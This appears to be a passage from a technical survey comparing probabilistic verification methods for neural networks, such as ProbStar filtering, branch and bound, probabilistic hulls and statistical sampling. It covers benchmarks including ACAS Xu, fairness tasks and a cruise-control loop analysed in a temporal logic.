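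PV solved all 18 problems, while FairSquare solved 14 within 15 minutes. On those 14, PV's median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44 seconds.

The original distributions allow impossible inputs such as negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues clipped them to realistic ranges, most problems became faster to solve and three of the fairness verdicts changed to "unfair". But one problem that had taken 56 seconds was still unsolved after 15 minutes. Its bounds converged very slowly, which suggests that clipping had moved probability into a region where the network's decision boundary is complicated.

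#### SpaceScanner

SpaceScanner is a more relevant comparison here because, like ProbStar, it divides the input space into polytopes. Its developers, Converse and colleagues, tested how ACAS Xu network 1-1 responds when two of its five inputs vary by up to 5 per cent of their range around a fixed point. Boetius and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 points and five possible outputs, giving 125 problems. They ran PV on each problem until the gap was at most 0.001.

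PV took 21 seconds on average, with a median of 6 and a maximum of 209. Converse and colleagues reported an average of 33 minutes on a more powerful computer. The comparison is indirect, because SpaceScanner's code is not public and Boetius and colleagues had to draw new reference points at random. It also provides little evidence about problems in which all five inputs vary.

#### ProVe_SLR

ProVe_SLR is a branch-and-bound tool that calculates the exact violation rate for uniformly distributed inputs. The table compares it with PV on ACAS Xu property P2, with uniform inputs instead of StarV's Gaussian ones.

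| Network | Exact rate | ProVe_SLR's time | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4-9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0–3.31% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% |
| 5-8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% |

PV ran on a four-core processor from 2013, and ProVe_SLR on a much newer machine with a graphics card. But the two tools solve different problems, since PV stopped with a gap and ProVe_SLR did not.

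The table also shows that the gap closes slowly. In a space of five inputs, the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is a four-dimensional surface. Halving the width of the boxes along it roughly halves their total probability but multiplies their number by 2⁴, or 16. By this reasoning, 60 times as much time should shrink the gap by a factor of 60^(1/4), about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the measured gap shrank by a factor of 2.7 for network 4-3 and 2.6 for network 5-8. If the pattern continued, shrinking the gap by another factor of 10 would take about 10,000 times as long.

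Network 4-9 did better, with a factor of more than 7. It has the fewest violations of the three networks, so more of its early gap probably came from loose output limits than from boxes that actually cross the boundary.

Some ACAS Xu problems are much harder. After an hour, PV had only narrowed the probability of a violation to between 0 and 30 per cent for network 1-9 on property 7, and to between 0 and 15 per cent for network 2-9 on property 8.

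#### MiniACSIncome

Boetius and colleagues built MiniACSIncome to find PV's limits. It tests whether a network with ten hidden neurons treats men and women alike when it uses US census data, with between one and eight variables per person, to predict who earns more than $50,000.

| Variables | Possible inputs | PV's time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 382 | 121 s |
| 4 | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | 190,000 | 367 s |
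| 6 | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | more than 1 hour |

From three variables to seven, each new variable nearly doubled the time. This is exponential growth, but much slower than the growth in the number of possible inputs. Trying every input was faster than PV for up to three variables and slower after that.

The size of the network had little effect on PV's running time. With four variables, PV took about as long on a layer of 10,000 neurons as on a layer of ten. Boetius and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the larger networks were no more accurate and may have had equally simple decision boundaries. The result still fits the idea that PV's work depends on the shape of the boundary and not on the number of linear pieces.

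### Splitting on neurons

An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and halving one pixel's range barely changes the bounds on the output. BaB-prob, the algorithm of Wang and Tsiotras, instead splits on the sign of a neuron's input, as ProbStar does. Unlike ProbStar, it can bound the probability without splitting every unstable neuron, because it encloses the output of each unsplit neuron between straight lines.

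A branch in BaB-prob is a list of sign conditions. For each branch, the algorithm calculates one linear function below the output and one above it. A condition such as "the output is at least 2" must hold where the lower function is at least 2, and can hold only where the upper function is. The probabilities of these two regions give the branch's lower and upper bounds. BaB-prob treats sign conditions the same way when they depend on neurons it has not yet split. It adds up the bounds of all the branches, then splits the branch with the largest gap between its bounds.

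In the absolute-value network, the root branch gives only the bounds 0 and 0.9973. Suppose BaB-prob splits on the first neuron, whose input is x. Where x is positive, that neuron outputs x and the other outputs a value between 0 and 1.5 − 0.5x, so the total lies between x and 0.5x + 1.5. The lower function reaches 2 when x is at least 2, and the upper one when x is at least 1, so this branch contributes between 0.0214 and 0.1573. The negative branch contributes between 0 and 0.1573, which makes the overall bounds 0.0214 and 0.3146. Splitting both branches on the second neuron removes the remaining bounding lines and gives the exact answer, 0.0428.

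BaB-prob's main theoretical advantage over cutting the input into boxes is that it reaches the exact violation probability after finitely many splits, because a ReLU network has finitely many neurons. It can even decide a requirement whose limit equals that probability.

The drawback is that the branches are polytopes again. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimate each probability from 100,000 random samples, so the version they tested is only probably sound. They report a confidence above 99.99 per cent for more than 99.5 per cent of the problems it solved. The confidence figure is somewhat optimistic because the calculation does not account for the algorithm using the same estimates to determine when to stop.

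#### BaB-prob against PV

Wang and Tsiotras added Gaussian noise to inputs and asked whether the network kept the desired output with probability at least 0.95. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within two minutes on benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, an annual verification competition. One version of BaB-prob splits neurons layer by layer, and the other ranks them by how much a split should help.

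| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob, layer by layer | BaB-prob, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| linearizenn | 4 | 100 | 95.0 | 81.7 |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 91.7 | 100 | 100 |
| safenlp (text) | 30 | 41.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| collins_rul_cnn | 400–800 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| relusplitter (digits) | 784 | 18.8 | 100 | 96.3 |
| cora | 784–3,072 | 17.2 | 58.9 | 34.4 |
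| cifar100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 7.0 | 52.0 | 57.0 |

PV wins on ACAS Xu and linearizenn, and BaB-prob wins on every benchmark with 30 or more inputs. BaB-prob also wins on cersyve, so the number of inputs doesn't fully explain the results.

The difference is even larger on some image networks that Wang and Tsiotras trained. On a digit-recognition network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, PV solved 23 per cent of the problems, while the layer-by-layer version of BaB-prob solved all of them. PROVEN, which never splits, also matched or beat PV on nearly all of these networks. PROVEN compares a linear function with the Gaussian directly, whereas PV must prove an entire box safe before it can count any of the box's probability.

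The experiments may understate PV's speed, because PV was designed for large batches and Wang and Tsiotras let both algorithms process only four or eight branches at a time on most problems. A larger batch would probably help more on ACAS Xu than on images, where each extra split achieves little. Wang and Tsiotras did not test ProbStar.

### Letting samples choose the cuts

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* returns to splitting the input space, but tries to choose better places to split. Its "probabilistic hulls" are boxes aligned with the Gaussian's axes, so their probabilities can be computed with the error function.

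The method takes the most probable undecided box, draws random inputs from it and runs the network on them. If it finds both safe and unsafe outputs, it favours samples whose outputs lie close to the border of the forbidden region. It then fits a regression tree, which predicts a value through a series of cuts such as "is input 3 below 0.7?". The leaves of the tree become the new boxes, and CROWN tries to classify each one. The samples only decide where to cut, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down but cannot make its bounds wrong.

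#### The direct comparison with ProbStar

The hull paper contains the only direct comparison between input splitting of this kind and ProbStar filtering. It covers the nine ACAS Xu networks under P2, and all the methods stop refining regions with a probability below 10⁻⁵. The hull method therefore uses a fixed cut-off in these experiments, as the filter does, although its main algorithm stops at a chosen gap.

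The paper's gaps for ProbStar include the 0.0134 of probability outside the input box. The hull method's gaps probably include it too, because none of its lower bounds on safety exceeds the input probability. The table subtracts 0.0134 from the hull gaps and uses the 2023 figures for ProbStar. The times, in seconds, are for parallel runs.

| Network | Hull gap | ProbStar gap | Hull time | ProbStar time |
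|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.002 | 0.053 | 47 | 316 |
| 2-2 | 0.054 | 0.075 | 241 | 430 |
| 2-9 | 0.032 | 0.107 | 249 | 747 |
| 3-1 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 190 | 274 |
| 3-6 | 0.054 | 0.086 | 360 | 577 |
| 3-7 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 386 | 465 |
| 4-1 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 155 | 347 |
| 4-7 | 0.052 | 0.087 | 382 | 436 |
| 5-3 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 81 | 145 |

The hull method gives the narrower interval for every network, and all nine of its intervals contain the exact values reported in 2023. ProbStar still finds more of the violations than the hull method in at least eight cases, as it did against DSZ.

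The result for network 1-6 is by far the most impressive, but it is the least representative because the developers chose the method's settings by trying 250 combinations on that problem.

The running times are weaker evidence than the gaps. The hull method ran on a graphics card, which ProbStar cannot use. The paper also lists running times without parallel processing, and for ProbStar these are 8.996 times as long as the parallel ones on all nine networks. Separate measurements would not give such a constant ratio, so one set was almost certainly calculated from the other.

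The paper's branch-and-bound baseline timed out after two hours on all nine networks. The baseline always cuts the longest side, the rule that did badly on the fairness problems, so its timeouts don't show that PV would fail. The paper gives no bounds for the unfinished runs, although branch and bound has valid bounds at every moment. In Boetius and colleagues' own tests on eight of these networks, PV's gaps after one minute on the old four-core computer were between 0.005 and 0.052, narrower than ProbStar's in every case. Those tests used a uniform distribution, however, so the results are only a hint of how PV would compare with ProbStar on the same problem.

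#### The rocket networks

The hull paper raises the cut-off to 10⁻³ for the rocket-landing networks, which have nine inputs. The last two columns show earlier results with finer settings.

| Case | Hull gap, 10⁻³ | ProbStar gap, 10⁻³ | ProbStar gap, 10⁻⁵ | DSZ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1, network 0 | 0.651 | 0.715 | 0.067 | 0.034 |
| Property 2, network 0 | 0.263 | 0.832 | 0.105 | 0.014 |
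| Property 1, network 1 | 0.230 | 0.554 | 0.054 | 0.020 |
| Property 2, network 1 | 0.079 | 0.357 | 0.016 | 0.00055 |

The hull method beat ProbStar at the same cut-off and took 23 to 172 seconds without parallel processing, compared with 320 to 598 for ProbStar. But most of these intervals are too wide to be very useful. DSZ, with its hand-chosen cells, produced intervals at least ten times narrower than the hull method's in 69 to 84 seconds.

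Unlike ProbStar's probability calculation, the hull method also works with smooth activation functions. On nine tanh networks trained to imitate the ACAS Xu networks, it produced narrower intervals than the longest-side baseline in every case and always finished within the 30-minute limit.

### Which method suits which problem?

The experiments support some general advice, but several parts of it rest on reasoning alone.

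| Situation | Likely better choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About five inputs, moderate gap | Cutting boxes, with well-chosen cuts | Measured against ProbStar (hulls) and BaB-prob (PV) |
| Dozens of inputs or more | Splitting on neurons | Measured for BaB-prob against PV; not for ProbStar |
| Few unstable neurons | ProbStar or BaB-prob | Reasoned |
| Many unstable neurons, simple boundary | Cutting boxes | Reasoned; PV's times on wide networks agree |
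| Very small gap required | Exact analysis, if it can finish | Reasoned; PV's slow convergence agrees |
| Smooth activation functions | Cutting boxes | Measured against a simple baseline only |

A method that splits on unstable neurons soon runs out of splits and reaches the exact answer if there are only a few of them. If there are many, the number of pieces can grow very large even where every output is safe, and a verifier that splits the input into boxes can ignore most of those pieces.

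The spread of the input probability affects the methods differently. A filter works well when most of the probability falls in a few large pieces, wherever they lie. Cutting boxes works well when little probability lies near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. A narrow Gaussian centred far from that boundary suits both. If the Gaussian is centred on the boundary, the filter may still keep a few large pieces and measure their unsafe parts, while PV has to cut its most probable boxes repeatedly. The clipped fairness problem that PV could not solve is some evidence for this, but no published experiment varies the spread of the inputs and runs both methods.

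## When is sampling enough?

Plain Monte Carlo sampling, the simplest alternative to these verifiers, runs the network on n independent random inputs. If k of them violate the property, the estimated violation probability is p̂ = k/n.

### From a count to an interval

When the sample contains a fair number of violations, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for p is

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

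The earlier one-input example network fails on 6.56 per cent of its allowed inputs. A random sample of 1,000 inputs might contain 66 violations, which gives an interval from 0.051 to 0.081. That interval is narrower than the filtered bounds at p_f = 0.05, which were 0.044 and 0.087.

The formula breaks down when violations are rare. With k = 0 it gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the network were certainly safe. A better approach is to find the largest p that is still plausible after n safe draws. All n draws are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper limit

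u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 4.7/n after one violation and 9.2/n after four.

Estimating a small probability accurately takes far more draws than showing that it is small. The standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. For this to be 10 per cent, np must be 100, so a probability of 10⁻⁵ requires ten million draws. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general form of this rule, 10^(r+2) draws for a probability near 10^(−r). Even then, about a third of estimates miss by more than 10 per cent. Getting within 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 1.96² times as many draws, or about 38 million. But 300,000 draws are enough to put the 95 per cent upper limit at 10⁻⁵ if all of them are safe.

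### Confidence against certainty

The table gives the number of draws, all safe, needed to show that p is below a given limit. The second row uses the filtered upper bound for ACAS Xu network 1-6 under P2.

| Limit on p | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for a one-in-a-billion risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 197 |
| 0.0538 | 55 | 375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 20,713 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 207,000 |
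| 0.00001 | about 300,000 | about 2.1 million |

StarV took 228 seconds to calculate the bound of 0.0538. A user who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of error could reach the same limit by running the network 375 times. The four violations that Tran and colleagues found in ten million runs, which took less than four minutes, put the 95 per cent upper limit at about 0.0000009, almost 60,000 times lower than the filtered bound. (StarV's exact value conflicts with this sample, but it is also thousands of times below 0.0538.)

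Filtering could not determine whether network 1-6 meets a limit of one in ten thousand. At the speed of StarV's test, 30,000 runs would take less than a second. The chance that all 30,000 runs are safe is 76 per cent if StarV's exact value is right and 99 per cent if its sampling estimate is right.

A 95 per cent upper confidence limit falls below the true probability in up to one in 20 samples. Testing all 45 ACAS Xu networks on ten properties at this level could therefore produce about 22 wrong limits. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically as the accepted risk shrinks, so reducing the risk from one in 20 to one in a billion takes about seven times as many draws.

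A sound bound avoids the risk of an unlucky sample but can be very wide. For a network this small, a one-in-a-billion risk matters less than doubts about the input distribution, which affect both methods. It also seems less worrying than the errors in ProbStar's numerical integration.

The number of draws does not depend on how many inputs or neurons the network has, or on its activation functions. The user needs only a way to draw from the input distribution, such as a simulator, not a formula for it. The limits above assume that the user fixes n in advance. Someone who keeps drawing until the result looks good needs a method with a stopping rule.

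### PROVERO: testing a limit

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presented an early tool of this kind, PROVERO, which treats the network as a black box and tests whether p is at most a limit θ. The user also chooses a margin η and an error rate δ. If p is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is above θ + η, it returns "no" with at least that probability. It gives no guarantee when p is between θ and θ + η.

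The obvious approach is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the estimate with the limit. Baluta and colleagues calculate how many samples this takes using Chernoff bounds, which cap the probability that a sample average is far from the true average. The approach needs 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples, or over 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, even if p is far from the limit.

PROVERO starts with easier questions. To tell p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂, it needs

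(√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

draws, which is a small number if θ₁ and θ₂ are far apart. It therefore tests wide intervals on both sides of the limit first, then halves them until a test gives a clear answer or the intervals are as narrow as η. Each test gets a share of δ, so that the total risk of error stays within δ. With a limit of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 draws instead of 55 million.

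Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 image classifiers with between 3,000 and 50 million hidden units, checking how often small changes to an image alter its label. PROVERO reached a verdict in more than 95 per cent of cases, within 10 minutes per image for the smaller networks and 33 minutes for the larger ones. ERAN, a verifier based on over-approximation, timed out on the five largest networks. PROVERO also works on networks that use randomness internally, which ERAN does not accept.

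Some of these verdicts are weaker than the threshold θ suggests. At one setting, with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, a "yes" supports only the claim that p is at most 0.0011, which is eleven times θ. PROVERO used about 80,000 draws per image at this setting. If an analyst had fixed that number in advance and seen no violations, the simple formula would have given a 99 per cent upper limit on p of about 0.00006.

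### ε-ProVe: finding safe regions

ε-ProVe (Marzari et al., 2023) shows where violations occur, which a count of them doesn't. It uses branch and bound to sort the input box into safe and unsafe regions, but checks each region with a random sample instead of a proof. It draws n inputs from a region and runs the network on them. If all the outputs are safe, it labels the region safe, and if all are unsafe, it labels the region unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the region in two and repeats the process on each half, down to a minimum side length ε.

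The guarantee comes from the zero-violation formula. If all n draws from a region are safe, at least a fraction R of the region is safe with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. Because one analysis can return thousands of regions, each region needs a much higher confidence than the whole set. ε-ProVe needs about 3,250 draws per region to give 99.9 per cent confidence that at least 99.5 per cent of every region is safe, with up to 10,000 regions. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 draws per region.

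On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 78.5 per cent of the input box safe in 0.4 seconds. The exact share is 79.1 per cent, which took almost four hours to compute. For ACAS Xu network 2-1 under P2, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to find 2,462 safe regions that cover 97.5 per cent of the box. Plain sampling with a million points estimated the safe share at 99.25 per cent in 0.6 seconds. Plain sampling is therefore faster and more accurate if the user only wants the safe share, while ε-ProVe is useful when the user needs to know where the safe regions are. Boetius and colleagues report that their sound branch-and-bound verifier, PV, compares favourably even with ε-ProVe, which would leave less reason to accept a statistical guarantee on small networks.

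Up to 0.5 per cent of each "safe" region may still be unsafe, so these settings can't show that the unsafe share is within a limit of 0.1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.001 per cent would take about 1.6 million samples per region.

Marzari and colleagues also prove a minimum for how much of the safe area ε-ProVe finds, but the proof requires R to be greater than 1 − εᵈ, where d is the number of inputs and every input range has length 1. With five inputs and R = 0.995, ε would have to be more than a third of each range, and the formula then gives no positive minimum. The good coverage on ACAS Xu is an experimental result.

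### Rare events

When p is very small, almost all the inputs that plain sampling draws are safe. One remedy is importance sampling, which draws more often from regions where violations are suspected and gives each violation a smaller weight to compensate. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) combines this with verification. It first uses over-approximation to enclose the inputs that might violate the property, then uses importance sampling to estimate how many of them do.

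Another remedy is multilevel splitting, which *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb et al., 2018) adapts to neural networks. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to a violation. For P2, this could be the "clear of conflict" output minus the largest of the other four, which is positive exactly when the property fails. The method draws a batch of inputs, keeps the highest-scoring 10%, and takes random steps from these to generate new inputs that score no lower than the lowest one kept. It repeats this until it reaches inputs that violate the property. A probability of 10⁻⁵ becomes a product of five factors of about 0.1, each easy to estimate.

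In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate that this method needs roughly 100,000 runs for a probability of 10⁻⁵, compared with ten million for plain sampling. However, the new inputs are not independent of the old ones, so the simple confidence limits no longer apply. And if some violations lie in a pocket surrounded by low-scoring inputs, the batch may never reach them, and the estimate will be too low.

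Recent work has mainly improved the choice of score and the range of networks. SCARCE learns its score from labelled examples instead of using one designed by an expert. On handwritten digits with random perturbations, its estimates were on average within about 0.00002 of the true rate of 0.0040, while a conventional version of the method gave 0.0096. The result is good evidence that a badly tuned splitting method can be wrong by a factor of two, but it is a weak test of rare events, because plain sampling can estimate such a rate within 10 per cent in only about 25,000 runs.

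Assuming that no stage overestimates its factor on average, SCARCE also guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This gives a lower bound on the true probability, but a safety argument needs an upper bound.

Two other results reach much smaller probabilities. In language models, the event may be that a random text leads the model to produce a particular word fragment next. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that importance sampling fails if it can't find any text that triggers the event. They instead fit a distribution to the network's internal activations and calculate the probability from that. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, run multilevel splitting on such a fitted distribution. They tested it on transformers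 with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using about four billion random texts as the reference. Importance sampling often returned zero. Their method avoided this problem and was less biased than Wu and Hilton's, which tends to overestimate. But its errors varied more between targets, and it sometimes seriously underestimated the probability because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails.

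In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) avoid running samples. Their setting is close to StarV's, with ReLU networks and Gaussian inputs, but they pass summary statistics of the activations, rather than sets, from layer to layer. The method estimated probabilities near two in a million with an error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. But the networks had random weights, and the method has good guarantees only for such untrained networks.

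Estimating the probability of rare events now takes much less computation, but none of these three recent methods gives an upper bound on the violation probability that a user could compare with a requirement.

### What a sample cannot show

No number of safe samples proves that a network is safe. For ACAS Xu network 3-3 under P2, every input that ε-ProVe sampled was safe, but Marzari and colleagues still needed a conventional verifier to confirm that no violation exists.

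Sampling can easily miss a rare violation. Network 5-3, for example, has a reported violation probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ under P2. If that figure is right, ten million draws have a 98 per cent chance of containing no violation. Finding the first would take about 560 million draws on average, or nearly four hours at the speed of StarV's sampling test. The filtered analysis, which doesn't depend on hitting unsafe inputs by chance, found violations in 140 seconds.

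Sampling finds individual violating points, whereas ProbStar analysis returns whole polytopes of violations. ε-ProVe can label a whole box unsafe, but only with a stated confidence, and some points in the box may be safe.

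## Does filtering work for control loops and properties over time?

A network that controls a machine runs many times in a row. At each step it reads the state of the system and chooses an action, the system moves, and the new state becomes the network's next input. Tran and colleagues extend ProbStar analysis to such closed loops when the controlled system, called the plant, is linear:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, where uₜ = f(xₜ).

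Here xₜ is the state at step t, uₜ is the network's action, and the matrices A and B describe the plant. Suppose the verifier holds a set of states xₜ = cₜ + Vₜα. The network may split this set, but on each part the action is again linear in α, say uₜ = eₜ + Eₜα. The next state is then

xₜ₊₁ = (Acₜ + Beₜ) + (AVₜ + BEₜ)α.

The coefficients α are still those of the initial state and have the same Gaussian distribution. The plant adds no inequalities, so only the network splits sets. A trace is a sequence of reachable sets that follows one choice of branches.

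### How fast the sets multiply

If the network cuts every set into k parts at every step, there are kᵀ sets after T steps. Whether this happens depends on the loop. For example, a plant with a single state, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, and a network that computes u = ReLU(x) + 3ReLU(−x) − 1 together give xₜ₊₁ = 2|xₜ| − 1. This loop maps each half of the interval [−1, 1] onto the whole interval, so every set splits in two at every step, and there are 2ᵀ sets after T steps.

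A network that computes u = −0.5ReLU(x) + 1.5ReLU(−x) gives xₜ₊₁ = 0.5|xₜ| instead. After the first step the state is never negative, so the number of sets stays at two however long the loop runs. Controllers that steer a system towards a steady state should behave more like this one, although a real network may have many switching points near that state.

With the first network, filtering fails abruptly. If the initial state is uniform between −1 and 1 and the threshold p_f is 0.01, there are 64 sets after six steps, each with probability 0.0156, and the filter keeps them all. After seven steps there are 128 sets, each with probability 0.0078, so the filter discards them all and the gap jumps from 0 to 1.

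### How the discarded mass adds up

Let I be the input probability, dₜ the probability that the filter discards during step t, and sₜ the probability of the sets that survive it. Each is a probability of initial states, which splitting and moving a set preserve, so sₜ = sₜ₋₁ − dₜ, starting from s₀ = I. After T steps,

D = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T = I − s_T.

The verifier stops following a set once it discards that set, so the sum counts each initial state at most once and D can never exceed I.

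If a tool reported each loss as a share of the remaining probability, adding the losses would overstate the total. Losing 1 per cent of the remaining probability at each of 50 steps removes 39.5 per cent of the input probability (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395), while adding the losses gives 50 per cent.

A single run also gives bounds for every shorter period. Anything the filter discards after step ten doesn't affect a property that concerns only the first ten steps, so filtering adds at most d₁ + … + d₁₀ to that property's gap. At a fixed threshold, the total discarded mass never decreases as the number of steps grows.

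As in a single pass, at most I/p_f sets survive each check, which helps to limit the work but not the discarded mass.

For some properties, the verifier could avoid part of this loss. If the property is that the system never enters a forbidden region, a trajectory that has entered it can't become safe again. The verifier could count the probability of those trajectories as a violation and stop following them, so that later splits don't reduce their probability below the threshold.

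### A logic for sets that change over time

Many requirements concern the order and duration of events. For example, a car may briefly come too close to the one ahead but must not stay there. Tran and colleagues express such requirements in ProbStar Temporal Logic (ProbStarTL), presented at HSCC in 2025. A formula in this logic describes a sequence of reachable sets, and the verifier translates the formula into linear inequalities on α.

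| Formula | Meaning at step t | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The state satisfies a linear inequality, p·xₜ ≤ q | Adds (pVₜ)α ≤ q − p·cₜ to the predicate |
| ¬μ | The state does not satisfy it | Adds the reversed inequality |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Both formulas hold | Combines their inequalities |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | At least one holds | Keeps them as alternatives |
| ○φ | φ holds at the next step | Uses the set for step t + 1 |
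| □[a,b] φ | φ holds at every step from t + a to t + b | Combines the inequalities for all those steps |
| ◇[a,b] φ | φ holds at some step from t + a to t + b | Keeps one alternative per step |

StarV rewrites a further operator, "until", in terms of "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇).

The tool first rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold. It then substitutes the reachable sets from the traces, which turns the conditions into inequalities on α. Each alternative becomes a ProbStar Sᵢ, and the formula holds exactly on the union S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ.

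The list can become very long. The formula □[0,9] ◇[0,5] μ requires that, for each of ten steps, μ holds at that step or one of the next five. Each step therefore has six alternatives, and multiplying out gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations before the tool removes duplicates and impossible ones.

### Why the probabilities do not simply add

The output sets of a single pass through a network come from separate parts of the input space, and so do different traces. But alternatives within the same trace can overlap, because one trajectory may satisfy the formula in several ways.

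In the loop xₜ₊₁ = 2|xₜ| − 1, suppose the formula requires x to be at least 0.5 at step 0 or step 1. With a uniform initial state, there are three alternatives:

| Trace | Condition | Initial states | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ positive | x₀ ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 |
| x₀ positive | x₁ ≥ 0.5 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.125 |
| x₀ negative | x₁ ≥ 0.5 | −1 to −0.75 | 0.125 |

The probabilities sum to 0.5, but the second interval lies inside the first, so the correct answer is 0.375. To correct for overlaps in general, Tran uses the inclusion-exclusion formula:

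P(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) = Σ P(Sᵢ) − Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ) + Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ ∩ Sₖ) − …

The second sum covers every pair, the third every triple, and so on. An intersection of ProbStars from the same trace is a ProbStar with a longer predicate, so the verifier can compute every term. But n alternatives produce 2ⁿ − 1 terms (1,023 for ten alternatives and over a billion for thirty), and each term may need its own numerical integral.

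StarV therefore also has an approximate algorithm that bounds the probability of the union. Tran gives the largest single P(Sᵢ) as a lower bound. The standard upper bound is the sum of all the P(Sᵢ), or the input probability if that is smaller. In the example, these bounds are 0.25 and 0.5.

Because different traces don't overlap, a verifier can get a better lower bound by taking the probability of the most likely alternative within each trace and adding the results. Here, that gives 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, the exact answer. The verifier could also subtract the joint probability of every pair of alternatives from the plain sum, which always gives a valid lower bound, though sometimes a negative one.

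Filtering adds a second source of uncertainty. If the union over the surviving traces has a probability between ℓ and u, the formula holds with probability between ℓ and u + D. The gap between these two bounds is (u − ℓ) + D. Lowering the threshold reduces only D, while calculating more intersections reduces only u − ℓ.

### Cruise control over 10, 20 and 30 steps

Tran applies the logic to an adaptive cruise control system, in which a network controls a car that follows another. The safe distance is 10 + 1.4v, where v is the speed of the following car, so at 30 metres per second it is 52 metres. The formula is

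◇[0,T] ( too close ∧ □[0,5] too close ).

The formula holds if, at some step up to T, the cars are too close and stay too close for the next five steps, so a high probability is undesirable. The formula requires the unsafe distance to occur, although Tran's description in words, "if two cars are in unsafe distance", suggests a conditional.

The alternatives in the table below are those for a single trace.

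| T | Published interval | Width | Alternatives | Inclusion-exclusion terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 11 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 0.01902 to 0.01907 | 0.00005 | 21 | about 2.1 million |
| 30 | 0.0121 to 0.0125 | 0.0004 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |

The intervals are narrow, but they can't all be right if they describe the same system and initial states. The upper bound for T = 30 steps is well below the lower bound for T = 20. The probability can't fall as T grows, because any trajectory that satisfies the formula for T = 20 also satisfies it for T = 30.

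This discrepancy could arise if the program left the discarded mass out of the upper bound, because it would then lose more probability at every step. A filter that adds the discarded mass to the upper bound could not cause it. Errors in numerical integration, a different set of initial states or a misprint could also explain it. Tran does not comment on the discrepancy.

Tran doesn't state the filtering threshold for these runs, or how much of each interval's width comes from filtering rather than from the bounds on the union. If the ten-step interval includes the discarded probability mass, the filter removed at most about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, allowing for rounding. A single discarded set with probability just below 10⁻⁵, the threshold StarV used for ACAS Xu, would have made that interval 250,000 times as wide. At 30 steps, the interval is wide enough to include about 40 such sets.

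The simplest union bounds would produce intervals this narrow only if one alternative held nearly all the probability. That is plausible for T = 10, where the danger may appear only in the last few steps. It is less clear for the longer periods, because neighbouring alternatives share five of their six steps and probably overlap heavily.

For this formula, the verifier can calculate the union exactly with less computation by requiring each dangerous period to begin at step 0 or straight after a safe step. This doesn't change the union, but two such periods can then occur in the same trajectory only if they start at least seven steps apart. Inclusion-exclusion then needs at most 21 integrals per trace for T = 10, 210 for T = 20 and 2,036 for T = 30. StarV's developers do not describe this shortcut, which relies on this formula's structure.

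### Speed compared with the neurosymbolic method

The neurosymbolic method, an earlier approach to temporal properties, turns the formula and the whole control loop into one large feedforward network and calculates its reachable outputs. These outputs are a range of robustness values, which measure how far a trajectory is from breaking the property. Tran and colleagues compared the two methods on the cruise control system, using a different property from the one above.

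| Steps | ProbStarTL, seconds | Neurosymbolic, seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 76.0 | 12.9 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 137.2 | 15.0 |
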